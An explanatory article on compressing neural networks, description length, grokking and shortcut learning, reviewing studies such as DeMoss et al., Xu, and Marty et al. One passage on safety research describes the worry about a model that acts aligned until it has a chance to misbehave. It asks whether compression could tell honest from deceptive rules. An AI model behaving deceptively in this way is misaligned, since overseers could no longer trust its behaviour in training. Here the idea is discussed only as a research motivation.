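# Compressing neural networks to study what they learn and why they generalise

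## What compressing a network means and why it may show what the network learned

Compressing a neural network means storing the trained network in fewer bits than its raw weights take up, with little loss of performance. Companies do this because a smaller model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. A much smaller group of researchers, some of them in AI safety, uses compression to measure what a network has learned. If a network still works after heavy compression, what it learned can probably be written in few bits, which may show whether it found a general rule or memorised its examples.

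A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes pixel values and outputs a label. A language model takes text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training runs examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs get worse) and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, works through the examples in small random batches. The aim is generalisation, which means good performance on data not used in training. This new data may come from the same source as the training data ("in distribution") or from a different one ("out of distribution"). The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data.

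### The random-label puzzle

The textbook account explains generalisation by how flexible a family of models is. A rigid family cannot fit noise, so if one of its members fits the training data well, it will probably fit new data too. Large networks, however, can fit noise, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced the labels in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones, so the labels had no relation to the images. Their network, a small version of the Inception image classifier with about 1.65 million weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the training set. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would give. With the true labels, and without the usual aids against overfitting, the same architecture also reached 100% in training but scored 85.75% on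 test images. Training on the random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and about a million training images, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning of the training settings.

The same architecture and training procedure can produce both a network that generalises and one that does not, so the architecture alone cannot explain the difference. The methods used to reduce overfitting cannot explain it either, since the network did nearly as well on real data without them.

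The puzzle is still open. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) review the answers computer scientists have offered and find that many of them share one strategy. Countless weight settings fit the training data perfectly, but training supposedly favours the simple ones, and the simple ones supposedly generalise. On this view, we should measure how simple each trained network is, but the obvious measures work badly. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* rejects two of them. The number of weights stays fixed during training, even though the network changes. The overall size of the weights can change while the network's function stays the same, because in many architectures one can multiply the weights going into a neuron by ten and divide those coming out by ten without affecting the output. The next candidate is the network's compressed size.

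### Four ways to shrink a network

Developers typically train weights as 32-bit or 16-bit floating-point numbers, according to *Compression Trinity*, a doctoral thesis on shrinking language models (Mozaffari, 2026). Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value in a small allowed set. With four bits per weight, the set has sixteen values, and a model with seven billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes instead of the 14 it needs at 16 bits. This rounding introduces error, which grows when a few weights are far larger than the rest, because the allowed values must spread out to cover them and most weights are then rounded to only a handful of values.

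Pruning sets weights to zero. Unstructured pruning removes individual weights that seem to matter least, which reduces accuracy relatively little but leaves an irregular pattern that graphics processors handle inefficiently. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, so the pruned network runs fast but loses more accuracy. The compressed size in bits must also include a record of where the zeros are. If half of the weights are removed in no particular pattern, this record takes about one bit per original weight.

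Low-rank factorization compresses a network's large weight matrices. It approximates an $m \times k$ matrix by the product of an $m \times r$ matrix and an $r \times k$ matrix, with $r$ much smaller than $m$ and $k$, so that $r(m+k)$ numbers replace $mk$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, choosing $r = 256$ reduces about 16.8 million numbers to about 2.1 million. This works well only to the extent that the original matrix is redundant, in the sense that its rows are nearly weighted sums of the same $r$ rows.

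Distillation trains a new, smaller "student" network to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists its weaknesses as the resources the teacher requires and students that fall short on complex reasoning. Distillation is also less useful than other compression methods for studying a trained network, because a good student shows that a network of its size can do the task but reveals little about how the teacher's weights store what the teacher learned.

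How compressible a network looks depends heavily on the method. Mozaffari compares several methods on Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, using average accuracy on eight tests. The uncompressed model scores 54.61%. Quantizing it to 4 bits cuts it to a quarter of its size and gives 53.63%, while zeroing two weights in every four only halves the size and gives 48.62%. At an eighth of the original size, 2-bit quantization scores 31.81%, which is close to guessing, but combining 4-bit quantization with unstructured pruning of half the weights scores 52.38% at the same nominal size. Testing only 2-bit quantization would therefore make the model appear to need far more bits than it does. A compression result gives an upper limit on what a network needs, and a better method may lower that limit.

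All four methods discard information, because lossless compression shrinks a network's weights very little. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) reports that the general-purpose program gzip reduced the 16-bit weights of a language model with 38 million parameters only to 92.2% of their original size, and that LZMA2, a stronger program, reduced them to 89.1%. Weights are almost like noise, with few patterns that such programs can use. The four methods instead save space by changing the weights in ways that barely affect the network's outputs. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to set a limit on that effect. The researcher chooses a loss tolerance $\epsilon$, the largest acceptable increase in loss, and compresses the network further until the loss has risen from $L$ to $L+\epsilon$. The amount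 of compression reached is the network's compressibility, which depends on the method, the tolerance and the data used to measure the loss. The intuition is that the less of its capacity a network used, the more it should be possible to compress it.

### Compressing data and compressing the model

In the same literature, "compression" can also mean using a model to compress data, which does not make the model smaller.

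The standard technique is arithmetic coding. Sender and receiver both hold the same language model. They start from the interval between 0 and 1 and divide it among the possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to the probability that the model assigns it. The sender keeps the share of the token that actually occurs, divides that share in the same way for the second token, and so on. If the first token had probability 1/2 and the second 1/4, the remaining interval has width 1/8, and three bits suffice to point to it. Write $q_t$ for the probability that the model, given the earlier tokens, assigned to the token that actually came in place $t$. A text of $T$ tokens then takes about

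$$\log_2 \frac{1}{q_1} + \log_2 \frac{1}{q_2} + \dots + \log_2 \frac{1}{q_T}$$

bits. Apart from the unit, this is the loss that developers minimise when they train a language model, so a better predictor is automatically a better compressor of text.

Delétang and colleagues tried this on one gigabyte of Wikipedia. Gzip compressed the file to 32.3% of its original size, and Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, compressed it to 8.3%. But the receiver needs Chinchilla to decompress the file, and the model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Including it brings the total to 14,008% of the original size. The team also trained a small Transformer (the architecture behind nearly all language models), with 3.2 million weights, on the first tenth of the same file. It compressed the file to 17.0% without its weights and 17.7% with them, the lowest total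 of all the compressors they compared on that file.

That total counts the bits needed for both the data and the model, so it involves both meanings of compression. Delétang and colleagues counted the model at its raw 16 bits per weight. Shrinking the model by any of the four methods lowers the total, which raises the question of how small the total can get.

### Description length and the two-part code

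The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it exactly under an agreed code. A two-part code first describes a model and then describes the data using that model. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to prefer the model that minimises the total length of the two parts.

Listing a thousand yes/no labels takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a rule that takes 50 bits to state gets all but 20 of them right. The message then needs 50 bits for the rule, about 10 for the number of errors (there are 1,001 possibilities) and about 138 for their positions ($\log_2 \binom{1000}{20}$), or about 198 in total. A more elaborate rule that takes 400 bits and makes no errors needs about 410, including the 10 for the error count. The minimum description length (MDL) principle therefore prefers the simple rule with exceptions, and this is how it guards against overfitting. If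 the labels are coin flips, a 50-bit rule chosen in advance will get about 500 of them wrong, and the message will take about 1,055 bits, which is longer than the list. For all but a tiny fraction of random labellings, no rule gives a message much shorter than the list, because there are far fewer short messages than possible labellings.

The same arithmetic applies to the random-label experiment. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images, and a random choice among ten classes carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, so the random labels amount to about 166,000 bits. A network that reproduces all of them from the images must hold at least about that much information, however it was trained or compressed. Its 1.65 million weights, at 32 bits each, have more than enough room, with a capacity of about 53 million bits. If a network trained on the true labels found regularities that distinguish cats from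 lorries, it may have a much shorter description, and a good enough compressor should be able to make it smaller than the network trained on random labels. Compression can therefore serve as a test for memorisation, but the argument is solid in only one direction. A network that has memorised noise must have a long description, but a network that has learned a general rule may also compress poorly. Training need not store the rule compactly, and trained weights retain a lot of randomness from their starting values, which an unsuitable compressor will preserve.

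A prequential code is another way to count the bits, and it doesn't require sending the trained network. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program. The sender encodes the first data point using the untrained network, and both sides then train on it. If that point was informative, the second takes slightly fewer bits, and the process repeats for the rest of the data. The total length is the sum of the losses along the way plus the length of the training program. Delétang and colleagues note that this gives better compression for networks with more weights than they need, but both the sender and receiver have to train the network.

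In his notebook entry *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi finds MDL very appealing but remains unconvinced, because somebody has to choose the code for the models and it is unclear whether MDL beats other complexity penalties in practice.

### Why nobody can compute the ideal measure

No single code is best, so the choice of code matters. The closest thing to a best code is to describe a string by the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. The length of that program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, which reflects every regularity a computer can exploit. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one language to the other.

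No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program, including the first, might be only a few thousand bits long. (If it were longer than a million bits, we could raise the threshold, which would add only a few digits to the program.) But it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Nor can we find a string's complexity by running every shorter program, because some of them run forever and no general procedure can tell which.

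Compression still gives an upper limit on Kolmogorov complexity. A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the original, so the original's complexity is at most their combined length. Compressing a network well is therefore firm evidence that it has a short description, but failing to do so is only weak evidence that none exists. For example, gzip can't exploit the pattern in the first million digits of π, even though a short program can print them.

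Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that the simplicity of an individual model is not a stable property, because a model that is short under one encoding can be long under another. They also point to the family of curves $\sin \alpha x$, which has a single parameter and looks simple, yet can fit arbitrarily large sets of labelled points with a suitable choice of $\alpha$. The classical theorems link generalisation to the limited flexibility of a class of models, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of none that links it to the simplicity of an individual model.

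A partial way round this is to fix the code before looking at the data. Fewer than $2^{k+1}$ messages have $k$ bits or fewer, so the networks with short codes form a small class, and the theorems about small classes apply to them. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept this counting argument but add that the guarantee comes entirely from the size of the class, since an equally small class of individually complicated networks would have the same guarantee. That seems right, and it gives compression a narrower role than the word "simplicity" suggests. A short code helps if researchers agreed on the code beforehand and if training, for whatever reason, tends to produce networks that are short under it.

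### What safety researchers want from it

Urdshals and colleagues start from the fact that loss alone cannot distinguish memorisation from a general solution. Two networks can reach the same loss even if one uses a large share of its weights to store examples and the other has learned a compact rule. A measurement that told them apart would help predict how a network behaves out of distribution. According to *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a 2025 talk on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, two models may also act identically on everything in training and then diverge once people use them. Safety researchers worry most about a model that merely acts aligned until it has an opportunity to misbehave. The speaker proposes examining the structure a model has learned, and offers the learning coefficient as something like the length of the program inside the network. The local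 learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the volume of nearby weight settings that perform almost as well as the trained network shrinks as the loss tolerance shrinks.

Description length can, at least in principle, distinguish a lookup table from a rule. It is much less clear that it can distinguish an honest rule from a deceptive one of similar length, and neither source gives a reason to expect deceptive rules to be consistently longer or shorter than honest ones.

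Researchers also have more specific reasons to study compression. If further training needs to add only a few bits of information to bring out an ability, the model probably already had it in latent form, whereas an ability that takes many bits is more likely to be new. A network with a short description might also have a short explanation, which matters to people trying to understand in human terms what a network computes. Knowing how far a capability can be compressed would help people judge how well developers need to protect their models' weights.

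Only a few people do this work, and they come from several places. Urdshals and three of his four co-authors belong to Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory (the mathematics behind the learning coefficient) to AI safety. The fifth, Edmund Lau, is at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which also funded the study. The study tested the theory on the open Pythia language models. Delétang and most of his colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and argued from information theory, without appealing to safety. Newcomers have also taken up the subject. Tana's *Compression and GenAI* (2024), a short project on the AI Safety Fundamentals course site, discusses the link between compression and inductive reasoning and suggests measuring how well models compress.

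One objection to funding compression research with safety money is that better compression mainly makes AI cheaper. Urdshals and colleagues note that, with a fixed stock of processors, halving the memory a model needs can double its operational value. They reply that an incentive this large already drives a great deal of private research, so the best methods in industry are probably ahead of anything public. This reply is convincing for compression methods. The Pythia study rounds weights to an evenly spaced grid and, in its pruning tests, deletes attention heads at random, and no company would learn much from either. The reply is less convincing for research on how far models can be compressed. A company deciding whether to invest in further compression would want to know how much room is left, just as a safety researcher would, and Urdshals and colleagues call the theoretical limit a key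 factor in the feedback loops that drive investment.

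## Networks that memorise first and generalise later

The random-label experiment compared a network trained on true labels with one trained on random labels. Some small networks allow a cleaner comparison, because the same network first memorises its training examples and much later, with no new data, learns the general rule. Power and colleagues first reported this behaviour, called grokking, in 2022.

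The standard task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 gives 13. There are 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, and the network sees the answers to only some of them. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer Transformer on 1,881 pairs. It got all of these right after about 500 training steps, but on the remaining pairs it did no better than chance (about 1%) for thousands of steps. Its accuracy on those pairs then jumped to almost 100%, after an average of 14,360 steps over ten runs. Five more runs with the same settings took between 9,200 and 26,500 steps.

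Training accuracy is perfect at both step 1,000 and step 30,000, but the network's description length may differ. A list of the 1,881 training answers takes about 12,400 bits, at $\log_2 97 \approx 6.6$ bits each, while the rule for modular addition fits on one line. If compressed size reflects what a network has learned, it should fall when the network switches from memorising the list to using the rule.

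### Compressing away the noise

In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, Branton DeMoss and four colleagues at the University of Oxford looked for this fall. They used a clock with 113 hours, which gives 12,769 equations per operation. One-layer Transformers learned addition and multiplication from 20% of the equations, and two-layer Transformers learned subtraction and division from 30%. They trained some networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, and some without it.

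Running a compression program directly on the weights shows almost nothing about what the network has learned, because the program also has to store the random noise in the weights. The compressed file barely changes size during training, apart from a slight dip at around 1,000 steps, when some of the networks generalise.

DeMoss and colleagues get round this by using the loss to decide which details matter. They adapted the idea from a 2014 study by Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, who simulated two liquids mixing and blurred the picture before compressing it. JPEG does something similar when it drops image detail that the eye does not notice. For a network, any set of weights within the loss tolerance $\epsilon$ is acceptable, however much the individual numbers have changed. The task is to find the one with the smallest file, and each attempt goes as follows:

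1. Split each weight matrix into a sum of simple rank-one matrices, each with a strength called a singular value. Keep the strongest ones, as many as it takes to reach a chosen share $\tau$ of the total strength.
2. Store the matrix in this form if that takes fewer numbers than the original. For a 128 by 512 matrix, this means keeping at most 102 of its 128 components.
3. Round every number to the nearest multiple of a chosen step $\Delta$.
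4. Compute the loss on the training data. If it has changed by less than $\epsilon$, compress the result with the standard program bzip2 and record the file size.

A search program tries different values of $\tau$ and $\Delta$ and keeps the smallest file. This compresses the networks 30 to 40 times better than the naive approach.

Once the noise is removed, the compressed size rises as expected while the network memorises, peaks at about the time it has memorised the whole training set, and falls as test accuracy rises. Networks trained without weight decay or similar regularisation also grow as they memorise, but they tend to stay large and never generalise. The measurement doesn't use the test equations, so the fall reflects a change in the weights.

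The main results use $\epsilon = 1$, which is a loose tolerance. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, as is usual, the compressed network can assign the correct training answers a typical probability as low as about 37%, compared with nearly 100% for the original. But the rise and fall also appears at other tolerances, so it does not depend on this choice.

The absolute sizes are less convincing. Going by the published dimensions, the one-layer network has roughly 225,000 weights, or about 0.9 megabytes at 32 bits each. A fortieth of that is more than 20 kilobytes, while a plain list of the answers to its roughly 2,554 training equations would take about 2.2 kilobytes. The measurement shows that the network became simpler, but the measured size is still far larger than the rule itself. None of the sizes was small enough to give a non-vacuous bound on test error.

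The pattern also depends on the compression method. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding alone, the files were about twice as large, and the rise and fall in complexity disappeared for networks trained with ordinary weight decay on addition and subtraction. Someone who tried only rounding on those networks would have concluded that complexity has little to do with grokking.

### Training for low rank

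Weight decay limits how large the weights get, but a network can still store information in their fine digits. DeMoss and colleagues therefore tried to make networks simpler during training in two further ways. They added random noise to the weights at every step, so that the network could not rely on details smaller than the noise. They also added a penalty to the loss, based on how evenly the strength of each weight matrix is spread over its components. If $\bar\sigma_i$ is the share of the total strength in component $i$, the spectral entropy is

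$$H = -\sum_i \bar\sigma_i \log \bar\sigma_i ,$$

and $e^H$ gives the effective rank, roughly the number of components that matter. Four equally strong components have an effective rank of 4. If one of the four has 97% of the strength and the others 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2.

The networks trained this way had the lowest effective rank and the smallest compressed size in the study. This is partly to be expected, because the penalty reduces the same rank that the compression procedure exploits. DeMoss and colleagues claim that their method causes grokking, but not that it makes networks generalise sooner than weight decay alone does. Networks trained with only weight decay also grokked, and those trained with the penalty had weight decay and noise as well, so the experiment cannot show what the penalty contributed to generalisation.

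### Counting linear mappings

Compressed size describes a network's weights, but Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023) had earlier proposed, in *Grokking as Compression*, measuring the complexity of the function the network computes. They start with a common type of network whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into regions and acts as a linear mapping within each, so a function that needs more regions is more complicated. The linear mapping number extends this count to networks with smooth units, which have no sharp regions.

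To compute it, one takes two inputs, moves from one to the other in a straight line and checks whether the outputs also move in a straight line. Liu and colleagues use 21 evenly spaced points and compute $r^2$, the squared correlation between position on the line and output, averaged over the outputs. A value of 1 means that a single linear mapping can serve both inputs. Repeating this for every pair of inputs gives a table $L$ of how well each pair can share a mapping, and the number of clusters in the table is roughly the number of mappings. To avoid a hard decision about where one cluster ends, they take the eigenvalues of $L$, scale their absolute values to add up to 1, and call the results $\tilde\lambda_i$. The linear mapping number is

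$$\mathrm{LMN} = 2^{S}, \qquad S = -\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \log_2 \tilde\lambda_i .$$

If the inputs form three equal clusters, with a perfect linear relation within each cluster and none between clusters, the formula gives exactly 3.

The experiments used three-layer fully connected networks trained to add on a 31-hour clock, compose rearrangements of four objects, and compute XOR (a comparison of binary digits) on five-digit binary numbers. The addition network had memorised its examples by step 200 and generalised by step 7,600. Between those steps, training accuracy could no longer improve, but the linear mapping number fell steadily and had a nearly linear relation to test loss. The weight norm (the square root of the sum of all squared weights) had a more complicated, curved relation to test loss.

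On XOR, the linear mapping number briefly rose again after the network had generalised, with turning points at 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network moved between two correct solutions. One has four cases for each of the five digits, or 20 in total. The other has three per digit, or 15 in total, because it treats (0,1) and (1,0) as the same. These totals match the turning points, but nobody has examined the inside of the network to check the explanation.

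This measure avoids a weakness of the weight norm, since a network that computes a single linear function always scores 1, whatever the size of its weights. However, it counts mappings without measuring how many bits each one needs. It was also informative only at the first hidden layer, because at the embedding and the second hidden layer it levelled off soon after memorisation. An untrained network is nearly linear too, so a low score means little unless the network fits its training data.

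### An algorithm spread across every matrix

Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, reports that the weight matrices of generalising networks have high rank, although one would expect low rank if such networks are simple. Xu trained Transformers with 315,000 to 2.2 million weights to compute $x+y$, $xy$ and $x^2+y^2$ modulo 97. Each network had a shared trunk and a separate output layer for each operation. The networks generalised at all fifteen combinations of three sizes and five strengths of weight decay.

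Xu then took the change in each trunk matrix over training and kept only its strongest components. With 50 components per matrix, which captured about 88% of the change by squared size, accuracy was still at chance level. With 64, accuracy ranged from 3% to 87%, and recovering the algorithm generally took 80 to 100. Yet the path of the whole network through training looked very simple. Xu recorded all the weights at many points during training, found the main directions in which they had moved, and rebuilt the final trunk from five of these, with accuracy between 93% and 99%. Xu calls this "holographic encoding" because the algorithm seems to lie in coordinated changes across all the matrices. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) offers the theoretical explanation that even a simple change in a network's outputs usually corresponds to a full-rank change in every weight matrix.

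Xu also writes that truncating even a single matrix destroys performance, but the experiment truncated all the trunk matrices at once, which is a much harsher test.

A plausible reason the result differs from that of DeMoss and colleagues is that they compressed the final weights $W$, while Xu compresses the difference $W - W_0$ from the starting weights $W_0$ and adds the result back to $W_0$. Strong weight decay erases most of the random starting values, so the difference has to contain nearly all of $-W_0$. Random matrices have full rank, so a truncated difference cancels $W_0$ only partly, and the rebuilt network contains noise that training had removed. If this is right, stronger weight decay should make truncation work worse, and it does. For the smallest network, accuracy with 64 components falls from 67% at the weakest weight decay to 3.5% at the strongest. Xu instead interprets this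 as a sign that weight decay makes the computation depend more on the weak components. Truncating the final weights of the same networks would be an easy way to test which explanation is right.

Measurements of final weights in other work support the low-rank picture. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) counts how many components are needed to carry 99% of a matrix's squared strength. In Transformers that had grokked, the two matrices of the feed-forward layer needed about 18 and 12 on average. In five runs that memorised without generalising, the same matrices needed 68 to 84 and 61 to 79. The remaining components may still matter, and Xu's results are a good reason to check, but these counts are hard to reconcile with the idea that grokked networks generally use the full rank of their matrices.

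Storing the five directions takes about five times as much space as storing the weights, because each direction contains a number for every weight it changes, so they are not a short description of the network either. Someone with the training program and data could recompute the directions instead of storing them, but could then recompute the network too. Directions fitted to the whole path would also end up near the final weights anyway, because the weights late in training are already close to them. Xu's experiment included no networks that memorised and never generalised, so it cannot show whether their paths are less simple.

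Replacing a 128 by 128 matrix with 64 components saves no space. A researcher who compressed these generalising networks only by lowering the rank of their weight changes would therefore judge them incompressible, and would judge the most strongly regularised ones the most complex. Xu's result gives only a loose upper limit on the networks' description length.

### Does simplification cause generalisation?

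DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. Their measurements show that the two occur together. Intervention experiments support the weaker claim that pressure towards simplicity can cause generalisation or make it happen sooner, but that a network can also become simpler in some respects without generalising.

Weight decay could cause both the fall in size and the generalisation. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the loss on new data drops just as all the weight matrices become low-rank, on image classification as well as modular arithmetic, and that neither happens without enough weight decay. Generalisation could also come first. Nanda and colleagues, who worked out the algorithm that a small Transformer uses for modular addition, divided its training into three stages: memorisation,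 formation of the general circuit, and clean-up. On that account, much of the fall in size may come from removing memorised answers that the general circuit has made unnecessary.

The order of events varies. In the runs by Truong and colleagues, the network's internal activity began to concentrate in fewer directions about 1,000 steps before the network generalised. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), also by Xu, studies networks that learn to handle nested brackets or to translate commands into actions. In these networks, the gap between the strongest component and the next was still small at the point of generalisation and kept growing long afterwards, so Xu regards the gap as a consequence of grokking.

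Some experiments penalise complexity directly. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) replaces weight decay with penalties that favour either zero weights or low-rank matrices. Networks trained on modular addition generalised under both penalties, but later when the penalty was weaker. Under the penalty favouring zeros, the weight norm rose as the network generalised. This is fairly good evidence that several kinds of simplicity can help networks generalise, and that small weights are not essential.

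Truong and colleagues tried to prevent simplification instead. They measured it by the spectral entropy of the network's internal activity, rather than the entropy of its weights. At every training step they mixed 10% of another example's activity into each example's, which kept the activity from concentrating. Generalisation came 5,020 steps later on average ($p = 0.044$, with ten runs in each group). When they also rescaled the weights to match the norm in ordinary runs, the delay was 8,304 steps, and 28 of 30 runs still generalised. However, mixing examples also makes the training task harder and changes the weight updates, either of which could cause a delay. Truong and colleagues acknowledge such side effects and do not claim to have shown causation in the strict sense.

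The clearest counterexample, from the same study, is a fully connected network that simplified its activity without learning the rule. The entropy of its activity fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the level of about 0.61 at which the Transformers generalised, but its test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. The type of network probably doesn't explain the failure, since Liu and colleagues got fully connected networks to generalise on modular addition.

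The weight norm seems to affect when a network generalises more than whether it does. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) recorded the norm at which networks normally grok, then held the norm at levels between 85% and 115% of that value throughout training. The networks generalised at every level, but the delay roughly doubled with each increase of ten percentage points. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes the effect to the size of each update relative to the weights. Small weights may therefore help because each training step changes the network more, rather than because they make the network simpler.

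Weight decay, which pushes a network towards small weights, can speed up generalisation, but too much can prevent it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varies the strength of weight decay on modular addition, with ten runs at each setting. At 0.01 no run generalised. At 0.1 and 1.0 all ten did, after an average of 12,700 and 2,100 steps respectively. At 2.0 only three generalised, much later, and at 5.0 none did. Very strong weight decay probably leaves the network too little capacity to represent even the rule.

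## Simplicity, shortcuts and training for short descriptions

In modular addition, the short rule was the one the researchers wanted, but most training data fit several rules, and the shortest may be one that nobody wanted. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting photographs into water birds and land birds. Most water birds appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by using only the background, but it will then mislabel a duck standing on grass. A shortcut is a feature like this background, which is easy to learn and predicts the label in training but not elsewhere.

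Researchers usually attribute shortcuts to simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) traces this idea through two studies. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues found that the language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another by surface cues such as shared words. In 2020, Shah and colleagues attributed such behaviour to simplicity bias. But the simplest rule can also be the right one. In *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, Ren and Sutherland consider mappings built from parts, such as one symbol for an object's colour and another for its shape. Such mappings handle new combinations correctly and have the shortest codes among one-to-one mappings.

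### When a longer rule pays for itself

Marty and colleagues use the two-part code to predict which feature a network will rely on. Sender and receiver both have the inputs, so the message contains only a rule and the labels. For a rule $p$ and $N$ training examples, its expected length is

$$L(p) + N\,c(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to state the rule and $c(p)$ is the average number needed to send one label with the rule's help. Plotted against $N$, each rule gives a straight line. A cheap, inaccurate rule starts low and rises steeply, while a costly, accurate one starts high and rises slowly.

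Suppose the labels are yes or no, in equal numbers. A shortcut takes 20 bits to state and is right on 90% of the training examples. The true rule takes 200 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors costs $0.1\log_2 10 + 0.9\log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.47$ bits per label, which gives these totals:

| Training examples | Listing the labels | Shortcut | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 bits | 29 bits | 200 bits |
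| 100 | 100 bits | 67 bits | 200 bits |
| 384 | 384 bits | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 489 bits | 200 bits |

Up to 37 examples, the shortest message is the plain list, which is memorisation. From 38 to 383 it uses the shortcut, and from 384 onwards the true rule. The true rule takes 180 more bits to state than the shortcut but saves 0.47 bits per label, so it needs 384 examples to make up the difference. A learner that uses the shortcut on fewer examples has not failed, because the shortcut compresses that little data better than the true rule does.

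### Coloured digits and watermarks

To test whether networks switch where the code predicts, Marty and colleagues had a network sort images of handwritten digits into "below 5" and "5 or above". They coloured the digits so that colour also carried information about the label.

In one experiment, three quarters of the images followed one colour code and the rest followed the reverse. Colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always gave it. In the other, the two codes were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The team also flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape gave the right label only 85% of the time. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held one of 100 random patterns, or "watermarks", 50 for each colour code. A network that memorised all 100 could use them to identify the code and then predict every label, including the flipped ones,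 from the colour.

Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of each rule with a prequential code. For each feature, they shuffled all the other features, trained fresh networks on larger and larger samples, and added up how far the loss on new examples exceeded its eventual level. A feature counts as simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then trained networks with two hidden layers on the unshuffled data and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled one feature in the test images.

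In the colour experiment, the networks relied on colour when data were scarce and on the digit's shape when data were plentiful. In the watermark experiment, they relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes, then shifted to the watermarks as the data grew. More data made the networks more robust in the colour experiment but less robust in the watermark experiment. The team repeated the experiments while varying the amount of label noise, the reliability of the colour code and the number of watermarks. Across these settings, the predicted and observed switching points were nearly equal, with a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch because it only compares rules that use separate features.

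This is good evidence that one can predict which feature a network will rely on from how quickly networks learn each feature alone. It is weaker evidence that networks minimise the number of bits in their weights, because the complexity estimates came from the same kind of network whose behaviour they were meant to predict. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that the excess of a prequential code's length over the final loss is, on average, an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights, even though the code never sends those weights. But the proof assumes that the network fits its training labels almost perfectly and that the code is matched to the weights the training procedure tends to produce. A network that uses only the digits' shapes does not meet the first assumption when 15% of the labels are wrong.

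*Simple versus Short*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, warns more broadly against assuming that the simplicity bias of neural networks matches any simple notion of description length, because the usual theory linking Bayesian statistics to description length does not apply to these networks.

### Training directly for a short message

Marty and colleagues trained their networks in the ordinary way, minimising loss with a little weight decay. One could instead train a network to minimise the length of the two-part message, including the bits for its weights. That requires choosing a code for the weights, and a code may reward only some patterns, as the spectral-entropy penalty in the grokking experiments rewards only low rank.

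Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, ask for a code that misses no pattern a computer could exploit. Let $R$ be a limit on running time and memory, and consider a family of networks that grows with $R$. A family of codes is asymptotically optimal if, for every dataset and every $R$,

$$\min_{h}\,[\,L_R(h) + D(h)\,] \;\le\; \min_{f}\,[\,K_R(f) + D(f)\,] + c .$$

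On the left, $h$ is a setting of the network's weights, $L_R(h)$ is its length under the code, and $D(h)$ is the number of bits needed for the labels given the network's predictions. On the right, $K_R(f)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the function $f$ within the limits, and $D(f)$ is the number of bits needed for the labels given the predictions of $f$. The constant $c$ does not depend on the dataset or on $R$. As the networks grow, their shortest message therefore becomes as short as any computer program could achieve, to within a fixed number of bits.

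Shaw and colleagues prove that such codes exist for Transformer encoders, which read a whole input at once and are often used for classification. The proof turns a Transformer into an interpreter by using fixed weights in its attention and feed-forward layers to simulate a simple universal computer. Adjustable vectors placed before the input hold the program. The number of layers grows with the running time the program is allowed, and the input window grows with the memory it is allowed. Each bit of the program then adds one bit to the code length.

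This code would be useless as a training objective because it rules out all weights that do not form the interpreter. The second theorem allows a more flexible code that ordinary training methods can work with. Groups of weights share a mixture of bell curves, and a weight near one of the peaks takes few bits to encode. This works like a soft form of quantization. If half the weights are close to −1 and half are close to +1, a mixture with two narrow peaks can encode each weight in about one bit.

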